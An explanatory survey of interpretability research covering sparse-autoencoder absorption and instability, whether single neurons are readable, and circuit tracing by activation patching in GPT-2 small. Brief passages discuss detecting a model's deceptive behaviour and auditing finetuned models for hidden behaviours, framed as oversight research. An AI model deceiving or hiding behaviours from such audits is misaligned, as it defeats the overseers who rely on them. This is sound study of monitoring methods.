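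*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious problem, in which a specific feature absorbs part of a more general one. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along perpendicular directions, each with a value of 1. On the word "short", two separate features have a total activation of 2, but a single feature pointing halfway between those directions can rebuild the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder can therefore reduce its penalty by switching off the "starts with S" feature whenever the word is "short".

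To test this explanation, Chanin and colleagues made artificial data from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the autoencoder learned one feature for the first without the second and another for the two combined.

They found the same pattern in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. One feature detected tokens starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no false alarms and no misses), but it was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing the component along that direction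 eliminated the feature's effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Adding features therefore doesn't solve the problem. A diagram of how Gemma spells "short" might have no "starts with S" box even though the model uses that information, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model spells this word by a special method.

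### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a seed. If a network had one definite set of features and autoencoders found it reliably, changing the seed should make little difference to the features found.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations from Pythia 160M, a small language model, in the same order. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 features met this test. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did. Across nine Pythia runs with different random seeds, about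 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A concept can be missing from a diagram simply because of the seed. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, while longer training increased the overlap. Older ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common.

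The best defence against this objection is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the model was different and only the decoder directions had to match. The average also combines many features that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none.

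The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments. Removing a given number of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but each run's unstable features together covered much the same subspace. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same map using different directions, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Different runs could also divide the curve for Claude's character count into different features, since there is no exact point where one feature's range has to end and the next begin.

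These results suggest that the most influential boxes in a diagram are usually reproducible. But a reproducible feature can still be wrong. The sparsity penalty itself causes absorption, so autoencoders trained with different seeds may well have the same error.

### What the reconstruction loses

Another test is to replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse its predictions become. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides, and their largest, with 131,072 features, kept 94.5%.

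Such percentages can make the damage look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2, rises to 3 when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and would rise to 13 if the activations were all set to zero. The reconstruction then "recovers" 10 of 11 points, or 91%, but an increase from 2 to 3 is very large for a language model. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of forum posts, Bushnaq proposes measuring the damage by how much compute it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the damaged one. The best result he knew of was for a GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million features, which reduced the model to the level of one trained with a tenth of the compute. He guessed that for most autoencoders the fraction is between a hundredth and a tenth, or less.

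These figures are for a single autoencoder at one layer, and a diagram of a whole circuit may need one at every layer. Commenters in the thread accepted the concern, but noted that it is difficult to convert losses into compute and that an autoencoder can still be useful for particular tasks. The estimates are rough, but they show why a high recovery percentage is a poor measure of how much of a model a dictionary explains.

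### Features from random networks

Researchers can't interpret millions of features by hand, so they usually automate the work. A language model is given text that activates a feature and writes a description of the feature. The same model or another one then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

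In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, trained autoencoders on the activations and scored the interpretability of 100 features from each. The scores were often close to those for the trained models, especially for the larger ones. A high average score therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

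Even a random network processes the same word consistently, which is enough to produce a feature for that word. One feature from a random network, for example, responded to "Christian" both in "Christian leaders" and in "Hans Christian Andersen". Such features are easy to describe, which may explain the random networks' scores. When Heap and colleagues instead gave a trained model fresh random noise for every occurrence of every token, the scores fell to about chance.

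They also found that in trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar contrast after shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The shuffled model's dictionary contained many single-word features, and they could make little sense of the rest. Trained networks seem to yield richer features, but the standard scores alone don't show this.

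In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, these autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. When a single feature had to detect a given concept, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. When researchers used the features to edit facts, such as the country a city is in, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

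This comparison is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it looks. A direction can turn by 37 degrees and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting position. That is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was initially perpendicular to it. Training could therefore still change the features a lot. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variance that the autoencoder explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on autoencoders.

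Their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while a similar design, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200.

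Results from other artificial tests also vary widely. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 autoencoders recovered all 256 true features. On average they matched less than 4% of them, even though their reconstructions were almost perfect. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports recovery scores of about 0.9. Success appears to depend heavily on the autoencoder and the data, and researchers can't judge from a good reconstruction whether an autoencoder has found the true features.

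### The strong feature hypothesis

These tests assume that a network has a definite set of features to find. Paulo and Belrose trace this idea to the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie. That plan depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which says that a network works entirely by manipulating features stored as directions, and that each feature has a single meaning people can understand. The directions found in the Othello model support only the weaker claim that networks store some concepts as directions.

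One objection is that the world isn't already divided into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one feature, or each breed could have its own. A larger dictionary doesn't show which division is right, because with enough room it could have one feature for every training example. In Thorpe's example of coloured shapes, a large dictionary might learn sixteen features for the sixteen objects instead of four colours and four shapes, because training penalizes two active features more than one. The ideal set of features that Bricken and colleagues imagined splitting would eventually reach may therefore not exist.

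A system's behaviour can also reflect knowledge that no feature represents, a point the philosopher Daniel Dennett made about minds. A chess program may choose a move because it has searched a vast number of positions, and no single variable has to contain the reason. Similarly, a network might behave deceptively without a "deception" feature. Some features may be real but have no meaning outside a calculation, like a counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. Even an accurate feature for Arabic doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic.

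Defenders reply that directions are to be expected, because giving each concept its own direction is a natural solution for a network that has to combine concepts freely and make decisions based on each of them. They can also point to interventions that had the predicted effect, such as removing the Arabic feature. They add that the strong hypothesis is hard to test, because features that people can't understand would look much like no features at all. Much of the practical work doesn't depend on the strong hypothesis. Finding one deceptive feature would be informative even if the dictionary was incomplete, although guaranteeing that a model has none would require a complete dictionary.

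Bushnaq argues that a complete dictionary may be impossible even if every feature is a direction. He imagines a model with 1,000 animal features, such as "elephant", in a 50-dimensional space. Fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same space, so each animal is a particular mixture of attributes. Some circuits use the animal features, for example to look up facts about elephants, while others use the attributes to work out things like whether someone with allergies is at risk.

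If each box in the diagram is an animal, a circuit that uses size needs connections to all 1,000 boxes. If each box is an attribute, a circuit that uses "elephant" needs 50 connections. A dictionary can't include both sets at full strength, because each set already accounts for the whole activation vector and together they would add up to twice that vector. If both sets are included at half strength, every circuit needs connections to both kinds of box.

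One critic in the thread objected that the attributes are then the true features, since the model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq answered that the model can still add "tiny" to "elephant" with only modest interference, and that a diagram of attributes alone would hide the circuits that depend on "elephant". He has not shown that real models work like this, though he expects many do. He suggests reversing the order of work by first splitting the network's weights into simple circuits and then seeing which directions those circuits read and write.

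## Can single neurons be read after all?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they had concluded that a network's own neurons were too hard to label. In late 2026 several groups argued that this conclusion was wrong, or at least doesn't hold for current models. If they are right, the boxes in a circuit diagram could be actual parts of the network and still have readable labels.

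### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The case against reading single neurons began with examples such as the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons in language models then looked even harder to read. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for readability. That year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used language models to explain neurons, and only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

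Shone and Dunlap give two further reasons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, also seemed to involve many neurons at once.

Studies of image networks, including the ResNet50 study, also favoured directions over neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, published in 2025, compared neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Neurons gave a less complete account of the network, and people found them harder to understand. Both studies made only relative comparisons, though, and a neuron can be harder to understand than a direction and still be readable.

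Superposition seemed to explain why a single neuron responds to unrelated features. But if a network puts those features on one neuron only because they don't interfere with each other, many other arrangements would have worked about as well. A researcher then learns almost nothing from knowing which features share a neuron, and has to separate them before studying them.

### The car among the dogs

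The best-known example of superposition in a real network was the car feature that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had seen spread over dog neurons in InceptionV1. They thought the network stored "car" there to save room.

Storing a car feature across dog neurons is useful only if a later neuron can recover it. Suppose a car adds 1 to each of three dog neurons, while a dog adds 2 to one of them. A later neuron with a weight of 1 from each and a bias of −2 outputs 3 − 2 = 1 for the car and 2 − 2 = 0 for the dog. It can therefore detect cars even though none of the three dog neurons is a car neuron.

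Cammarata now says that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination. He explains the connections from cars to dog neurons as ordinary generalization and composition. He never saw another circuit like it, and as far as he knows, nobody has published one.

This retraction deserves some weight, since he helped find the original circuit and other researchers can check whether a later neuron uses the combination. It doesn't affect the toy-model results, because those networks do learn superposition, but it removes the example that persuaded many people that large networks do the same with their neurons. The connections in the original diagram were correct, but the claim that the dog neurons also stored information about cars depended on connections from them to a later car detector, which nobody had found.

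### Cleaner image networks

Cammarata thinks InceptionV1's late layers were hard to read mostly because of its architecture, and partly because weak tools made them look worse than they were. He retrained the network with changes originally meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version's last layer, 99 to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's.

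He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. These test superposition better than one clean network does, because if superposition occurs, a network with fewer neurons should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Instead, the neurons of smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

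The main toy models could not have shown this alternative, because their features were independent and no way of grouping them made more sense than any other. But different kinds of car have a lot in common, so a network can save room by treating them alike. When Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network on features that often occurred together, it placed them side by side if room was short, which is closer to what Cammarata describes.

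How readable a neuron is remains a matter of judgement, but he has put the retrained network online for others to browse. His account suggests that results from AlexNet may be weak evidence about newer designs. ResNet50 is harder for his account to explain, because it has shortcut connections that its designers added to make deep networks easier to train. In that study, the gap between neurons and directions was widest in the deepest layers, as he might expect, but there was a gap in the other layers too.

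### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to something similar to its original input, then to something similar to that. For example, a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" later also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the final neuron could easily mistake its responses for an arbitrary mixture.

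*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, first presented the idea in a subsection. Cammarata had not then watched neurons develop during training, but he since has, and he reports the same pattern everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find, which spread into neighbouring concepts.

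Almost any two concepts can be linked by enough small steps, so an explanation made up after the fact would prove little. Watching a neuron pick up "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" in that order during training is much better evidence.

Recursive generalization is less of a problem than superposition for someone reading a diagram, because a neuron's main function offers clues to its other ones. But the neuron still has those other functions, so a box labelled "iy" would be puzzling in a diagram of how a model responds to a question about home repairs.

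### Nine poles in ten

Cammarata's most quoted figure concerns Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It counts "poles", which come from the gated neurons in such models:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

The neuron's activation is SiLU(g) × u, where g and u are its two weighted sums. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, SiLU returns only about −0.14, so the activation is close to zero for either value of u. Thus g acts as a gate, and u determines the sign when the gate is open. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. These two signs are the neuron's poles, and they can serve different functions.

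In preliminary audits, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and they do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

The 90% figure counts poles, not neurons. If the jobs of a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one main job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still need two labels. The rise from 1.7% to 90% also doesn't measure how much models have improved, because the tools and the definition of success have changed too.

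The result also depends on how broadly a judge defines a concept. One neuron in the audit activates most strongly for the Titanic, and its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. A strict judge might count three jobs, while a lenient one might count only one, "ships and travel of that era". Including more weak activations usually adds more related jobs. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and found that, counting only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

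He thinks the exact percentage matters little, and says he kept a rough figure because early reviewers felt lost without one. He is more interested in why several things share a neuron. That is a reasonable priority for studying how networks learn, but anyone drawing a circuit diagram has to label each box, and a broad label supports weaker predictions than a narrow one.

The tool can also make a neuron seem less interpretable than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

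### Goodfire's measurements

Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in whether researchers can read networks. In November 2026 the company published a companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, that tests several of the claims more formally.

The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. A shared expert also processes every token. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

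A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06. That is a small change for such a large cut, but Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies here too, since a small rise in loss can correspond to a lot of training compute. An average can also hide damage to particular skills. Tigges and colleagues looked at reasoning separately and restored it by putting back activations for which both of the neuron's weighted sums were negative.

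In their second test, they traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron and which later ones used its output, across many of its activations. They then grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. On a diagram for a single prompt, readers could use its neighbours to tell which label applies, an advantage over judging each neuron by itself.

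In the third test, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, and a neuron can pass it even if it has more than one meaning. The description "cat faces or the fronts of cars", for example, would work very well for the InceptionV1 neuron.

Simulation is harder, because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The researchers first removed the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put the simulated activations in its place. This recovered 73% of the recoverable loss. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be recovered, the simulated activations would recover about 0.0058. The result applies only to strong activations, but it shows that the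 descriptions capture much of what the model uses the neuron for.

Tigges and colleagues argue that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that a short description can cover. This claim is narrower than the title of Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, might suggest, and they write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". Most of a neuron's influence comes from the top or bottom 3% of its activations, and the descriptions predict these activations best.

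### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

A neuron's output vector stays the same whatever input activates the neuron. In a study for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at the output vector as well as the texts that make a neuron fire. They used a tool called the J-lens to find the words that each vector makes more likely.

One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a question about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron fires, the kind many earlier studies relied on, doesn't mention the name, so it would be a poor label for the neuron in a circuit diagram. A good label would be "adds *John*".

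In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because that finding concerns what activates a neuron rather than what it adds. The arrows leaving a neuron may therefore be easier to label than the arrows entering it. The estimate depends on the J-lens, which may miss effects that don't correspond to any word.

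They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A diagram could then use the same label for a neuron's output wherever a later layer reads it.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model recalled a fact incorrectly, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. For the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel, they might include neurons for the Bible, authorship and the name John. In a circuit diagram, the fact would be spread over several boxes, each of which could have a sensible label.

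Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, had already made a similar case for circuits in November 2025. Their circuits, such as the one that finds a state's capital, consist of the model's own neurons. Earlier comparisons had seemed to favour learned features because these gave smaller circuits than neurons did. The Transluce researchers found that a better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap. Autoencoders and transcoders also leave a reconstruction error that has no readable label, and circuits made of neurons avoid it.

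Neurons are also useful in practice, though not always the best tool. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods.

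### How many neurons does a token need?

The sparsity figures in the Goodfire paper all come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they found the smallest number of neurons they could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

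Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of ordinary, non-expert models followed the same pattern:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
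|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with readable neurons, since a large model could have 286,000 active neurons with perfectly clear labels. But a complete diagram for even one token would be far too big for anyone to read. A diagram of a particular behaviour can be much smaller, because it leaves out neurons that affect only other aspects of the prediction.

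Part of the increase may also come from the limit itself. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, and 2.9% of a loss of 2 is 0.058, compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3. The larger model therefore has to stay closer to its original loss.

The Goodfire figure also rises when the shared expert is counted. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched, and with its neurons included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit, which is still sparse, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

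Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a router sends only medical text to one expert, which contains a neuron that responds to any noun. The neuron would look like a detector of medical nouns if it were measured only on that expert's tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens.

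The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the effect may be weaker because a token's identity has much less influence on which expert it goes to. The router is part of the network, and the noun neuron would process only medical nouns. But a diagram that showed the neuron without the router would attribute to the neuron a distinction that the router had made.

### Unusual text

Any description of a neuron also depends on the text researchers used to produce it. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what text Goodfire used and suggests trying nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself, and glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that can set off strange behaviour.

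People turned to interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour that ordinary testing misses, but descriptions that work on ordinary text could still fail in those cases. The author therefore proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

One of Goodfire's results partly addresses this objection. A model used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions must apply beyond the examples that produced them. But text written to fit the descriptions can't reveal triggers that they leave out. Finding those requires text chosen without looking at the descriptions. Outsiders can now look for such triggers in a public release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, which Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced in November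 2026.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical well-trained transformer close to full capacity uses superposition to compress features in the residual stream, but not in its neurons.

Her first reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The second is that the residual stream needs compression far more than the neurons do, because the neurons that write to it greatly outnumber its dimensions. Third, a network could correct the errors that superposition among neurons causes, as in the design by Hänni and colleagues, but she thinks the correction would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Finally, she points to parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler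 parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

The first three reasons are arguments about what would be efficient, and the fourth is only as reliable as the decomposition. Adler and Shavit's construction shows that a layer can in principle compute far more features than it has neurons, but Linsefors claims that there is little reason for trained transformers to do so.

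Language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, but they can do this without unrelated concepts having to share a neuron. Each fact that Shone and Dunlap traced was spread over several readable neurons, and a neuron can contribute to many facts. A thousand neurons can form more than 166 million different groups of three, although Thorpe's coloured shapes showed that some sets of combinations are hard for a later neuron to decode.

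The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemantic neurons from superposition, which can affect any set of activations. Suppose one perfectly readable neuron adds a vector for "Colorado" to the residual stream and another adds a vector for "John", both of length 1 and 80 degrees apart. A later neuron that reads along the "John" vector gets 1 when only "John" is present and 0.17 when only "Colorado" is present. The two vectors interfere even though both neurons' boxes in the circuit diagram have accurate labels.

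### What would improve in a diagram

Readable neurons would mainly improve the boxes in a circuit diagram. Neurons are part of the original network, so changing the random seed or dictionary size can't add them to the diagram or remove them. Researchers can also follow the same neuron as a model changes, without training a new dictionary each time. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after finetuning (further training for a particular purpose), which helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in the finetuned models.

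Even if single neurons are readable, a circuit diagram can need many boxes for one concept, as it does for the facts in Llama. Labelling each neuron correctly would also not reveal the curved shape of the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which appears only when researchers look at several directions together. Nor would it explain what determines which information attention heads move between tokens. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, considers the MLP layers fairly tractable already but expects attention and the residual stream to require other methods.

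The arrows would still be hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even a perfect set of features would have to interact through the narrow residual stream. Two features that never occur together in real text can therefore have a strong connection that is useless or harmful to the model. The same applies to neurons, because they use the same stream. If the "Colorado" neuron in the example reached an activation of 10, the later neuron would receive 1.7 from it, more than it gets from "John" at an activation of 1. A diagram drawn from the weights would include an arrow for this connection, even if both boxes were labeled correctly.

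## How do researchers decide which connections to draw?

In a transformer, almost every part can affect almost every later part through the residual stream, so a diagram with every possible arrow would be unreadable. Researchers try to draw only the connections that matter for a particular behaviour. One way to find them is to change parts of the network and see whether the output changes. Another is to rewrite the network's computation on a single prompt as a sum of contributions from features that people can interpret, and draw only the largest contributions.

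### Removing and replacing activations

The simplest test of whether a part matters is to ablate it by setting its output to zero. This can do damage unrelated to the information the part carries. Suppose an attention head's output is always between 4.9 and 5.1, and later parts work properly only if they receive about 5. Setting the output to 0 disrupts them even if the small variations carry no information. Replacing it with its average, 5, removes the variation but still gives later parts the value they need.

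Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. A researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks some piece of information. They then run the normal prompt again with one activation from the corrupted run, and let the model compute everything after it as usual. Barez and colleagues define the effect as a difference:

effect = score on the normal run − score on the patched run

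Researchers often measure the effect of a patch by how much it changes the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right next token minus its score for a wrong one. If the model gives the right token, "Mary", 12 and the wrong one, "John", 8, the logit difference is 4. If patching one head changes these scores to 10 and 9, the difference falls to 1, so the effect is 3.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment tests. Suppose the normal prompt mentions Mary once and John twice, and the corrupted one replaces "Mary" with "Anna". Patching can then reveal parts of the network that carry Mary's name, but not parts that only detect the repetition of "John", because "John" is repeated in both prompts.

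Path patching can test a single connection because it changes a head's output only where one chosen later part of the model receives it. Ordinary patching, which changes the whole head's output, doesn't show which of the head's outgoing connections matters. If head A affects the model's output both directly and through head B, ordinary patching measures the two routes together.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

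Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The example is now historical, since the model dates from 2019 and has only 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. But much later work followed the study's approach, and researchers still use the task. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the roughly one in five prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong in that paper's test.

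The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so they kept the grammar but contained no repeated name.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads of seven types:

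| Type of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Marks the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction | At the second "John", uses that mark to locate the first |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", locates the first directly |
| S-inhibition | Carries this information to the end of the prompt, where it turns attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
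| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Raises the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, John.

The researchers started at the output and worked backward. They first patched the direct path from each head to the output, and the logit difference fell most when they patched three heads in the last few layers. These heads gave the right name an average of 59% of their attention. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it gave all its attention to a particular name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers. Patching two other heads, the negative name movers, made the logit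 difference larger.

Researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head's attention is set by comparing a vector from the current position, called the query, with vectors from earlier positions. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries identified four S-inhibition heads. These heads attend mainly to the second "John", and without their signal the name movers attend more to the first "John". The signal encodes both which name to avoid and where it first occurred, and the position matters more.

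The researchers then traced the connections one step further back, to the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering only the information about position in these heads' outputs reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect. The arrows from these heads therefore represent information about position in the text rather than a name, which a reader couldn't tell from the arrows alone.

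Wang and colleagues then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the original performance. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads came at least as close, so the score can't show which diagram is right.

A harder test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and check that their performance falls by a similar amount. It did when the researchers removed randomly chosen heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the performance of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, so the circuit must leave out something that the model can use.

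The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John gives her the drink raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. In a control where the inserted sentence was about John, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

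The researchers studied only attention heads and left the MLP layers in place. The model still worked when they removed almost any single MLP layer, but it failed when they removed every MLP layer after the first. The behaviour depends on these layers, but the diagram has no boxes for them.

### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, mostly repeating the same experiment. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, ACDC, that automates these repeated experiments. A researcher still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the score and what counts as a node.

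ACDC starts with all the connections and works backward from the output. At each node, it temporarily replaces the activation on each incoming edge in turn with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions barely change, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. It measures the change with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, it would delete an edge whose removal raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.12, and keep one whose removal raises it from 0.12 to 0.30.

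One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. (The total is higher than the 10,296 edges mentioned earlier because ACDC divides the model more finely.)

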